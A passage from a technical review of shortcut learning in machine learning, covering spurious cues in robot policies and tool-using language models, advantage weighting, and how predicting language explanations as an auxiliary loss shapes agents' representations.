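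Xing and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly pooling ties an irrelevant factor, such as the camera angle, to a relevant one, such as the object's position. For two equally large datasets that share no camera angles and no positions, and within which the two factors are independent, the normalised mutual information is

4 / (C + 4)

C is the total diversity, the sum of both factors' entropies, in bits, across both datasets. If each dataset has one camera angle and one position, C is 0 and the formula gives 1, so the angle reveals the position completely. If each has four equally likely angles and four equally likely positions, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the formula gives 1/3. More diversity does not help if it makes the factors dependent on each other within a dataset. In one experiment, one model's success rate on new combinations fell to zero when the number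 of camera angles was raised from 2 to 10 but each task was given its own angle.

The researchers also trained π0, a pretrained robot policy, on a real arm. One task always appeared from one camera angle and another task from a second angle. When the researchers swapped the angles, the robot's success rate on the instructed task was 0.2. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised the rate to 0.75 and removed the shortcut. These demonstrations showed that the camera angle does not determine the task, without including the swapped combinations.

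Whether a policy learns a shortcut depends on the model as well as the dataset. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle. When the angles were swapped, π0 attempted the task its training had paired with the angle, instead of the instructed one, in 99% of trials, and its successor π0.5 did so in every trial. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, although it completed the instructed task in only 10% of trials. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language made some versions take the shortcut.

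To counter the shortcut, Gerigk and colleagues add a classifier that learns to identify the task from the visual features, and train the visual part of the network to make this difficult. The visual cue then keeps changing during training, so the instruction becomes a more dependable way to identify the task. For π0, the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0% and the success rate rose from 0% to 48%. The method requires a task label for each demonstration, and they tested it only on pairs of tasks. It was also unreliable for π0.5: in one of three training runs, the policy still followed the camera about 90% of the time.

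### Language models that search for no reason

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can learn shortcuts when choosing tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers attached an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one kind. One cue for the factual questions was a made-up label that looked like an entry in a web index.

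The trained model then received mathematical questions, each with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the web-index label raised the model's search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. On harder problems of the type used in training, the label raised the rate by 19.9 percentage points. Two other cues that suggested looking something up raised it by 7.7 to 21.7 points, depending on the cue and the problems. The same labels hardly changed the search rate of a model trained without any cue.

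Checking the answers would not always have revealed the model's habit of searching. With the web-index label, it searched without success but still answered 83.0% of the GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 84.4% without the label. With another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the mathematical questions in training, but the cues did not make the model run noticeably more Python on factual questions of the type used in training. The researchers attribute this to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematical ones. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use reliably.

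This may happen because the researchers attached the cue to a kind of question rather than to a tool, so the cue starts to correlate with successful searches only once the model has learned to search on those questions. The correlation between cue and tool would then come partly from the model's own behaviour, as in policy confounding, and partly from the researchers' pairing of the cue with those questions.

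Competence alone is not enough, however; the cue apparently also has to suggest the tool. In a control experiment, code-like cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model learned those questions well. The effect also shrank as the correlation weakened. For the formatting cue, the effect on the harder problems was 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied factual questions, 11.7 points at a correlation of 80%, and zero at 70%.

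These results come from one model, with 30 training steps and a single run per condition, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% may be partly chance. The comparison between competent and incompetent tool use covers only two tools, which also differ in other ways. The cues were artificial, and the study does not show how often such correlations arise in ordinary training data.

### Changing the weights or adding a judge

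Two remedies work without explanations. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows that a standard ingredient of reinforcement learning can counteract policy confounding. Policy-gradient algorithms try out actions and then adjust the network to make each one more or less likely, in proportion to some weight. One possible weight is Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Another is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than average:

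A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

V(Φ(s)) is the average value of all the states and actions that share the representation Φ(s), weighted by how often they occur under the current policy. Suau proves that the advantage can also be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of these cases in which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and Q̃ is the average value of the other cases. The more common a state-action pair becomes, the less it influences training.

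His example is a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent starts near the key, fetches it and walks to the door. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without, minus a small penalty per step. The agent can always see whether it has the key, but it nearly always has it when it reaches the door, so it can learn to ignore the key and go by location. The table shows the two kinds of weight for a step towards the door from the last location, if the network represents only the location.

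| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key | Q with key | Q without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q as the weight, every success pushes the network to step towards the door from this location, while a failure has a weight of 0 and so has no effect. With the advantage as the weight, routine successes soon have almost no influence, but a rare failure pushes the network strongly away from the step. The network is therefore less likely to drop the key from its representation.

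In three gridworlds, including the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on the advantage did well both on and off their usual routes, while those trained on Q did poorly off them. This seems to conflict with the earlier T-Maze result, because PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suspected that the cause was rescaling. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which enlarges them again when they have become small. Agents trained with this rescaling did poorly off their usual routes.

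The advantage adds no information and does not change the gradient on average, so it matters only because training uses limited samples. It gives more weight to the informative cases the agent meets, so it cannot help when the agent meets none, as in the confounded odd-one-out room. Larger batches, which make rare cases more likely to appear, helped the agents trained on Q in two of the gridworlds but made little difference in the T-Maze. Suau tested only environments built to show the problem and does not claim that the resulting representations are guaranteed to be causal.

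The remedy of Yang and colleagues does add information. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges every tool call during training. It sees the question, the tool and the input to the tool, and decides whether a competent model could have answered the question without that tool. Each unnecessary call costs the agent 0.5:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × the number of unnecessary calls

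A correct answer with one needless search now scores 0.5 instead of 1. With this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematical questions with a cue. Its accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. These results cover only questions that need no search, so they do not show whether the penalty also discourages useful searches.

The extra information comes from the judge's knowledge of what a question requires, and the agent receives it as a number attached to a particular decision. The judge also writes a short reason for each verdict, but the reward depends only on the verdict.

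## How explanation prediction is added to an agent's training

Lampinen and colleagues train their agent on the words of an explanation instead of turning a verdict into a number. The agent learns to predict the explanation it is about to get, and its prediction errors adjust the same layers that its policy depends on. The simulated environment produces each explanation by filling in a sentence template according to the objects in the room and what the agent has just done. On their poster, they call the source of the explanations a teacher, but no person is involved.

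### From an image to a sentence

At each step, the image first goes through the *encoder*, a convolutional network that turns pixels into a single vector. In the grid world, the filters in its first layer are 9 pixels wide and move 9 pixels at a time, so each position covers exactly one tile. The 3D room needs a deeper encoder, a ResNet.

The vector and the reward from the previous step then enter the agent's memory, which is a four-layer transformer. This network compares the current input with stored representations of earlier inputs and combines the relevant ones. It outputs another vector, h, which represents the current situation given what the agent has seen so far.

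Several output modules, called heads, take h as input. The policy head has one hidden layer of 512 units and outputs a probability for each action. The value head has the same structure and estimates how much reward is still to come. A third head outputs a reconstruction of the input image. The explanation head is an LSTM, a small recurrent network that outputs one word at a time and updates its internal state after each. Its vocabulary has 1,000 words, more than the templates need, and it starts with no pretraining on English.

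Explanation prediction is an *auxiliary loss*, an extra training objective that shapes the network's representations but is not used to choose actions. The explanation head passes nothing to the policy head. The agent does not receive explanations as input and is not trained to act on them. At test time, no teacher provides explanations, and the explanation head can be removed without changing the agent's actions.

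### When the explanations come

In the grid world, the agent gets a property explanation whenever it stands next to an object and has not yet made its choice. Lampinen and colleagues give this example:

"This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner"

The attributes always come in the same order, and each hyphenated phrase counts as one word. If the agent is next to several objects, the environment picks one at random. In the 3D room, the explanation comes when the agent faces an object and is close enough to grab it.

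Reward explanations last for up to 16 steps after the choice in the grid world and 25 in the 3D room. For a correct choice, they name only the unique attribute. For a wrong one, they list everything that the object has in common with others:

"Incorrect because other objects are red horizontal-striped triangles or in-the-corner"

Cutting the repetition from 16 steps to one slowed learning only slightly in the grid world. Agents trained without explanations got the same extra steps so that their experience was otherwise identical.

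An agent can predict the explanation for a wrong choice without comparing any objects. Its memory receives the reward, which reveals whether the sentence starts with "Correct" or "Incorrect". A wrong object shares each of its attributes with some other object, so the rest of the sentence lists the attributes of the chosen object. To predict the explanation for a correct choice, the agent has to identify the one attribute that no other object has, which requires the comparison that the game depends on. An agent that chooses at random gets an explanation for a correct choice in only about one episode in four.

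### The loss and its weights

Training minimises a single number, the weighted sum of several losses:

L = L_policy + 0.5 × L_value − a × H + b × L_image + c × L_explanation

L_policy makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the value head had predicted, and L_value penalises errors in that prediction. Both come from V-trace, an algorithm for training setups in which many copies of the agent collect experience in parallel. It corrects for the fact that these copies run a slightly older policy than the one being updated. H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, so subtracting it from the loss encourages exploration. L_image measures the errors in the rebuilt image. The remaining weights depend on the task:

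| Weight | Grid world | 3D room | Experimentation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (entropy) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| b (image) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c (explanation) | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.2 |

The experimentation task is the version of the grid world in which agents can change the attributes of objects. The image loss is set to zero in the 3D room because it made little difference in the grid world.

The explanation loss adds up the errors over the words of the true sentence:

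L_explanation = −Σ log p(wᵢ)

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability that the explanation head gives to the i-th word. Lampinen and colleagues chose the explanation weight of 0.033 so that the weighted term would be roughly as large as the reinforcement learning losses early in training. The unweighted loss is large at first. A head that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 words has a loss of log 1000, or about 6.9, per word, which adds up to about 48 for the seven words of the property explanation. The weight reduces this to 1.6. The image loss is an average over pixels, so it starts at only about 0.7 if the decoder's initial guesses are all medium grey.

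### How the explanation error reaches the policy

Let θ stand for all the weights of the encoder and the memory, which together compute h, and let L_RL stand for the policy, value and entropy terms. Leaving out the image loss, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = (∂L_RL/∂h + c × ∂L_explanation/∂h) × ∂h/∂θ

The two terms in the bracket measure how each loss changes with a small change in h, and the last factor converts this into changes to the weights. The explanation loss therefore alters the encoder and the memory in the same way as the reward does. It has no direct effect on the weights of the policy head, which are not used to predict words. It does change the h that the policy head receives, but only the reward trains the policy head to use that h.

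The explanation error also persists when the reward error fades. For the correct word, the derivative of the loss with respect to the word's score is p − 1. If h contains no information about texture, the head can only guess among the six textures, so p is about 1/6 and the error is about 0.83 in size. The error stays that large until h carries the texture, even if the agent already earns the full reward by using position. The agent also gets the explanation signal much more often than the reward, at every step next to an object rather than once per episode.

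The two-feature classifier from the discussion of gradient starvation, with amplitudes of 3 and 1, can illustrate what this does to a decision. Suppose that an auxiliary loss makes the harder feature stand out more in the representation before the classifier starts to learn. Each feature's share of the margin is proportional to the square of its amplitude, which gives these values at a margin of 5:

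| Amplitude of the harder feature | Easy feature's contribution | Harder feature's contribution | Probability of the harder feature's label when the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.80 |

At an amplitude of 4, the harder feature outweighs the easy one when they conflict, although the labels and the rule for updating the classifier are unchanged. The easy feature still contributes 1.8, so the auxiliary loss has reduced the shortcut's relative influence without removing it.

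The result depends on when the amplitude rises. If it rises from 1 to 4 only after the classifier has reached a margin of 5, the harder feature's contribution jumps from 0.5 to 2, still well below the easy feature's 4.5. By then the error signal is so weak that the harder feature would need about 200,000 more units of training to catch up, compared with the 15 units it took to reach that margin. A real agent differs from this example because its representation and policy change together, and because it still has plenty of error to learn from if it fails in many episodes. Even so, the example suggests that an auxiliary loss works best if it shapes the representation before the policy settles.

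### Results in the two environments

Lampinen and colleagues trained agents with and without explanations on the basic odd-one-out game. The table shows the share of correct choices over the last 1% of training, with the standard deviation across runs. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Environment | Runs per condition | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
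| Grid world | 5 | 91.3% ± 0.7 | 61.9% ± 2.2 |
| 3D room | 3 | 92.7% ± 1.4 | 29.5% ± 0.7 |

Three or five runs is a small sample, but the gaps of 29 and 63 percentage points are far larger than the spread between runs. The 61.9% in the grid world comes mostly from the easy dimensions, position and colour. In the 3D room, the agents without explanations did little better than chance.

Both groups in the grid world also had to rebuild the image at every step. An image contains everything that a property explanation describes and much more, so the amount of information in the training targets can't account for the gap. In the 3D room, the agents without explanations had a lower learning rate, 0.00002 instead of 0.00005, because at higher rates their performance fell from chance level to below it. Lampinen and colleagues had searched for a good rate for each group, so the difference favours the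 baseline if anything.

### The agent learns the words before the task

The explanation loss dropped steeply early in training, well before the agents had mastered the game. Agents trained only on property explanations learned to predict them especially fast. Those trained only on reward explanations took longer, as one would expect, because some of these sentences require the agent to know which attribute is unique. Lampinen and colleagues take the fact that agents learned to predict explanations before they mastered the game as support for their idea that language makes the structure of the task easier to learn, and that learning this structure then helps the agent learn from reward. This order also fits the point about timing in the two-feature example.

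The early drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network can lower the loss a long way without recognising anything. Suppose the explanation head has learned the property template, including its three fixed words and which attributes can fill each of the other four places, but guesses the attributes blindly. If all 5,016 combinations in the grid world are equally common, the loss is log 5016, or about 8.5, compared with 48 for an untrained head. More than four-fifths of the loss would have gone before the agent could distinguish a triangle from a tee, and only the rest of the drop requires it to recognise what it observes.

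The explanations enter the agent only through the gradient that passes through h, so that gradient must be responsible for the whole difference between the two groups. It is less clear what the gradient changes. It could improve how the encoder recognises texture, how the memory stores objects that are out of view, or how the network compares objects. The order of learning is compatible with all three. A feature could also be easy to read out of h without the policy using it.

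Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the representations directly in a design that builds on this one. Their agents move through small gridworlds with a hidden goal and a reward only at the end. An extra head predicts a 90-token text describing the agent's position, the goal, the next subgoal, whether the last action made progress, and what the agent is carrying. Only 24 of the tokens vary. The researchers compared agents with and without this head on 60 tasks, with ten runs of each. Both kinds of agent did well when the goal object was already on the grid. In all 15 tasks where the agent had to produce the goal object by walking and picking things up, the extra head improved performance. Both kinds failed when a task required lining up objects on the way.

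The researchers also saved each network at 40 points during training and measured how much data a simple classifier needed to extract facts such as whether the target was in view. They report that the extra head made the state representation more compact and prevented the network's activity from collapsing into a few directions. These measurements come closer to testing the mechanism than the loss curves do. However, Nasir and colleagues note that such measures of capacity also rise when an agent learns to complete its task, so a richer representation could be partly a result of success. The text also contains the hidden goal and the steps of a plan, which the other agents never get in any form, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of describing a situation from the benefit of being told the goal.

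### Earlier auxiliary losses

Researchers gave agents extra things to predict before they used explanations for this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) added several objectives to an agent that plays first-person 3D games. The agent also had to learn how to change the pixels in each part of the image as much as possible, and to predict from three recent frames whether a reward was about to come. These tasks shared the agent's encoder, some also shared its memory, and their losses went into a weighted sum like the one above. Across 13 game levels, the average score rose from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, and the agent needed about a tenth of the experience to match the ordinary agent's best performance.

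Performance depended on what the agent had to predict. In a maze task, an agent that had to reconstruct its input image learned faster at first but ended up with a lower score than one with no extra objective. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that it focused too much on reconstructing irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. An explanation avoids this problem by leaving out most of the image.

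A year later, *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) used words as the prediction target. The agent received a one-word instruction, such as a colour or a shape, and had to walk to whichever of two objects matched it. It learned nothing in millions of episodes when trained on reward alone. It learned fastest when it also had to predict the instruction from what it saw, predict the next image, and carry out two of the tasks from the 2016 agent. Language remains part of the task in this setup, because the agent still needs an instruction after training.

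### Language as a bottleneck, or only as a target

In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) separately studied how descriptions available only during training could help a network. Their method makes the network base every decision on a description. In one task, the network sees four images that share a pattern, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and decides whether a fifth image fits. During training, it gets a description of each pattern and learns to judge images by it. In the test, it generates ten candidate descriptions, keeps the one that best fits the four images and applies it to the fifth. This method was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for both a similar network without language and one that only learned to predict the descriptions as an extra objective. In a second task, editing strings of letters by an unstated rule, the network with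 the extra objective was right 59% of the time, compared with 62% without language and 76% when decisions were based on descriptions.

These results seem to count against the design that Lampinen and colleagues later chose. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, found a likely reason for the failure in the image task. The earlier network had used one encoder for the four examples and another for the image to be judged, and only the first had learned from descriptions. In terms of the chain rule, the language gradient never reached half of the weights on which the decision depended. Their own network used a single encoder for all images and minimised

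L = L_classification + λ × L_language

L_language is the summed error in predicting the words, as in the explanation loss. λ was 20 for images of shapes and 5 for photographs of birds. After training, the researchers discarded the part of the model that produces words.

On the shapes, the network scored 67.3% and the bottleneck 66.6%, a difference within the margin of error, while a network trained without language scored 60.6%. On the birds, the network scored 61.2%, but the bottleneck scored only 54.0%, below the 58.0% of the network trained without language. The bottleneck has to generate a sentence about each new bird and base its decision on it. When there were few descriptions to learn from, these sentences contained mistakes that affected the decisions. A network that uses language only during training avoids this risk. Mu and colleagues conclude that most of the bottleneck's benefit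 came from predicting language during training.

Lampinen and colleagues applied this design to reinforcement learning, where the explanation can also depend on what the agent has just done. But predicting language does not help every agent. *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023) tested an auxiliary loss that trained an agent with text input to reconstruct the current image and text from its memory. This hardly changed performance, possibly because the agent could copy the text from its input without connecting it to anything it saw.

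### What is lost when the words are thrown away

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether robot policies should keep producing text after training. Some policies write out a plan and the positions of objects before each movement, which improves their generalisation but makes them slow. The paper compared several ways of using these texts in training and leaving them out afterwards. One was a plain auxiliary loss, in which half of each training batch taught the network to write the text and the other half taught it to move. This helped a little in simulation. Training on the texts first and on movements afterwards helped more, with a gain of 5.4 percentage points.

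In simulation, the best fast method placed the text before the movement in some training examples and omitted it from others. Its success rate on a standard set of tasks was around 90%, matching the policies that still wrote out all the text. Adding empty tokens, which give the network more computation but no content, did not improve performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to write the texts improves the network's representation, and that training the network to choose movements with the text in its context helps it use that representation. An auxiliary head like that of Lampinen and colleagues provides only the first benefit.

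On real robots, the policies that kept writing still did best, though they ran at about a third of the speed. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) assumes the words are unnecessary. It trains a robot policy to match its internal activity to descriptions of each phase of a movement, then discards the part that does the matching. However, *R³* (2026), which trains a model to guide a robot by reasoning in plain language, reports that reasoning while the robot acts led to better generalisation than using the same kind of text only in training.

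## Which explanations help, and whether their content matters

Predicting explanations might help an agent for reasons that have little to do with their content. An extra prediction task adds noise to a network's training even if its content is useless, and this noise can act as a regulariser. Lampinen and colleagues tested this possibility by training more agents with altered explanations or a different extra task.

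### The controls on the odd-one-out agent

The table lists the controls for the basic game. The researchers ran most of these in the grid world, where agents with full explanations chose correctly about 91% of the time and agents without them about 62%.

| What the agent gets in training | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that fit the room but ignore the agent's behaviour | 3 | Much slower learning, fairly similar success in the end |
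| Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms | 3 | No benefit |
| Image reconstruction without explanations | 5 | The 62% above |
| Explanations without image reconstruction | 2 | Success, as with reconstruction |
| Practice in finding objects by their properties | 2 | No better than no explanations |
| Explanations as input instead of target | 3 | No benefit |
| Explanations as both input and target | 3 | Worse than as target alone |
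| Property explanations only | 2 | Success, but slower than with both types |
| Reward explanations only | 2 | Success, but slower than with both types |

The random explanations are the most direct test of the rival hypothesis that noise or practice with structured sentences is enough to improve the agents. The environment picked a property explanation or a reward explanation with equal probability and filled in random attributes. The explanation head could still learn the sentence templates, and its remaining errors still sent a noisy gradient into the encoder and the memory. But these agents did about as badly as agents without explanations. This also suggests that learning the templates, which can account for most of the early drop in the explanation loss, does not improve play.

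The researchers tested explanations that did not depend on the agent's behaviour by listing every explanation the agent could receive in the current room and presenting a random one on about 10% of steps. For example, an agent standing next to a red triangle might have to predict the description of a blue square across the room. These explanations still helped in the basic game, but only agents with the full explanations learned anything in the experimentation task.

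However, this control changes the timing of the explanations as well as their link to behaviour, and makes them harder to predict. With four objects, there are eight possible sentences, one property explanation and one reward explanation for each object. Even an agent that has recognised everything in the room cannot know which sentence comes next. This uncertainty may partly explain the slower learning.

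The practice task tested whether an agent only needs to know the properties of objects, however it learns them. In half of the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. Giving the practice task and the odd-one-out game separate policy heads, in case they interfered with each other, made little difference. The practice task's failure to help is surprising, because property explanations teach the same attributes and were enough on their own. One difference is that a practice episode tests one attribute and ends in a single reward, while a property explanation trains the network on all four attributes at every step the agent spends next to an object. Agents given the practice task also spent only half of their episodes on the odd-one-out game.

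An agent can ignore explanations it receives as input. If it also has to predict them, it can copy them from input to output without learning anything about the room, which is probably why the combination did worse than prediction alone. (According to a figure caption in the paper, agents with explanations as input did better than those without, which contradicts the text.) Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether it would help to give the agent each explanation as input one step after predicting it, as is done with each word in a language model.

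Which type of explanation matters more depends on the task. In the 3D room, property explanations alone worked about as well as both types together, while reward explanations alone helped less. The agent has to remember objects that are out of view, and a property explanation trains it to encode the relevant attributes while it is looking at them, whereas a reward explanation comes too late to do this. On the hard levels of the experimentation task, agents learned something from reward explanations alone but nothing from property explanations alone, and they needed both to master the task within the training budget.

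Two or three runs are enough to tell an agent that learns the game from one that doesn't when the gap is tens of percentage points. They are weak evidence for finer comparisons, such as how much more slowly agents learn from one type of explanation than from both types together. All the controls also use the same family of games and the same sentence templates.

### Gains from meaningless cues

The clearest case in which the content of an explanation made no difference comes from visual question answering. Models for this task receive an image and a question about it, but often answer from the question alone because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this shortcut by giving the training and test sets different distributions of answers. Two methods, HINT and SCR, aim to correct it by making the model's answer more sensitive to image regions that people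 have marked as relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, replaced these regions with irrelevant or random ones. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant, from human cues | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
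| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, so Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by reducing the model's reliance on which answers were common in training. They then built a regulariser that uses no cues and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to only 1% of the training set gave a test accuracy of 48.9%. HINT and SCR lowered accuracy on a related dataset whose answer distribution does not change between training and test.

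The human cues did have some effect on which image regions the models relied on. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for about 30% of correct answers with HINT and about 20% with SCR. Both figures were higher than with irrelevant or random cues, but most correct answers still did not depend on the right part of the image. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) traces part of the problem to the models' input features, which often omit or misrepresent the relevant object. Training a model to attend to the marked region cannot help in those cases. Correcting the features made the methods much more effective in the paper's experiments.

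Content matters somewhat more in *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Some versions learned to predict only the score, while others also learned to explain it. Three other language models supplied the scores and explanations. Training with explanations gave a lower test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating.

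For the naturalness ratings, the researchers also replaced the explanations with random words from different sources:

- With random dictionary words, the model did about as well as without explanations, or slightly worse, on several test sets.
- With words drawn at random from the real explanations, it did consistently better than without explanations.
- With words drawn only from explanations of the same score, it did better still.
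- With the real explanations, it did best. Its mean squared error was between 0.011 and 0.014 on the seven test sets, compared with 0.016 to 0.019 without explanations.

Words taken from explanations of the same score still carry some content, because words typical of low ratings are a clue to why a conversation rates badly, even in the wrong order. Words drawn from all explanations have no such link to the score, so their benefit is better evidence that regularisation is responsible. Models trained without explanations often started to overfit after one pass through the data, which also fits this account. But the comparison with random words was measured at the end of the first pass, when overfitting should still be limited. The content of real explanations apparently adds a further benefit, although its exact subject may not matter much, since explanations of how confident the rater was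 worked about as well as explanations of the rating.

### Reports of no gain

Other studies found no benefit even from real explanations. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) reviews four studies in which language models learned to produce explanations as well as labels, and none found that this improved performance on the task. Hase and Bansal call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without getting better at the task.

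Their own experiments used explanations as inputs. The artificial task is to label sequences of 20 integers. One sequence starts with 962 and 1, and its label is 1 because it contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27) lists the two pairs of numbers that the code 962 stands for, and the 1 in the sequence selects the first pair. With 500 such codes and 5,000 training sequences, a model without explanations scored about 62%, while a model that could look up explanations from its training data scored over 98%. With ten times as many sequences, the model without explanations reached 87%.

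The explanations stopped helping when the two pairs always gave the same answer in training. Even with the correct explanation, the model scored only about 75% on a test that separated the pairs, probably by answering 1 whenever either pair indicated 1. Naming only the pair that mattered also failed, even when the two pairs were uncorrelated. The explanation was then just two extra integers after a list of integers, and nothing marked them as instructions about what to count. On three real datasets, looking up human explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

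In reinforcement learning, Tulli and colleagues (2020) found no benefit from explanations of actions in a simple environment with symbolic states. Lampinen and colleagues, who report this result, suspect that the explanations did not relate to the abstract structure of the task. An agent that receives symbols also doesn't need to learn to recognise colours or textures in pixels, so it has less to learn from an explanation.

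### What could reconcile the results

One difference is whether the learner overfits. A regulariser helps a network that does well in training but badly on new data, like the ordinary model on VQA-CPv2, whose accuracy fell from 84% in training to 40% on the test set. Without explanations, the odd-one-out agent fails even in training, where the simulator keeps producing new rooms. Explanations raised the agent's success in training, while the visual cues lowered the VQA model's training accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy along with test accuracy, because a model that has learned to look at the right regions should not need a large drop in training accuracy to improve its test accuracy.

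This difference could also explain why random content helped the language model but not the agent. The random explanations in the odd-one-out game use the vocabulary of the real ones, and Shah, Cogill and colleagues similarly drew words from real explanations. Such noise may help a language model that is adapting to 10,000 fixed examples, but it does not help an agent that has not yet found a policy for half of its task.

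A second difference is what information the learner already has or could easily infer. The most general of Hase and Bansal's six conditions for their approach is that the explanation must help the model infer something useful that it could not infer as well from the input. A pretrained language model may already have most of the information in a one-sentence explanation. The odd-one-out agent starts with no visual knowledge, and its reward is a single number per episode. The image classifiers of Mu and colleagues, which also benefited from predicting language, had only a few examples of each new category.

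Another condition is that the model can learn to interpret the explanation. Predicting explanations makes this easier for the agent, because its explanation head can use an attribute word only if the network connects that word to something in the room. An explanation given as input has no such built-in link, so the network has to learn its meaning through the task. The remaining conditions concern looking up explanations, and most do not apply to a prediction target. One that does is that an explanation of one example must be relevant to others. The templates satisfy this completely, since they describe every object in the same few words, whereas people explain each example differently.

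These differences do not explain every conflicting result. Shah, Cogill and colleagues used explanations as targets for a pretrained language model and found gains, which the four earlier studies did not. The newer study used explanations written by language models and measured errors on a rating scale rather than the share of correct answers, but no experiment has shown which of these changes matters.

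### Penalising the wrong features

An annotator can also mark the features that a model should not use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for relying on them. For each training example n and each input dimension d, such as a pixel, the annotator sets A_nd to 1 if the dimension should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

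The first term is the usual classification loss, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class k and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to it. The second term penalises sensitivity to the marked dimensions by squaring the derivative, which measures how much the model's output would change with a small change in the input x_nd. The third term keeps the weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant features rather than rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the derivatives of relevant features should be.

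They tested the penalty on tiny colour images that either of two rules would classify perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network consistently learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule, although the labels had not changed. The switch took annotations for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. With weaker penalties or fewer annotations, the network learned a mixture of both rules.

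This method demands a lot of the annotator, who must know which features are irrelevant in each example. Those features must also correspond to particular inputs. In the confounded room, an object's colour, shape and texture occupy the same pixels, so a mask over the pixels cannot mark texture as relevant and colour as irrelevant, though a sentence can. But a mask acts directly on the decision, whereas predicting a sentence only changes the representation, and the reward determines how the policy uses that representation.

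For cases where nobody knows the right rule, Ross and colleagues propose training a network, marking the inputs it relied on most, and training another that has to avoid them. An expert can then choose among the resulting models. On the colour images, the second network found the top-row rule, and a third network did no better than guessing. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* analyses such penalties theoretically, treating an explanation as a restriction on which models training may choose. An explanation then helps to the extent that it narrows the set of candidate models.

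Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, adapted visual annotation to reinforcement learning. A person watches part of an episode, judges an action as good or bad, and marks the objects that matter to the decision. An object tracker carries the marks over to other frames, and the system blurs everything else. The agent then learns that the blurring should make no difference, through the loss

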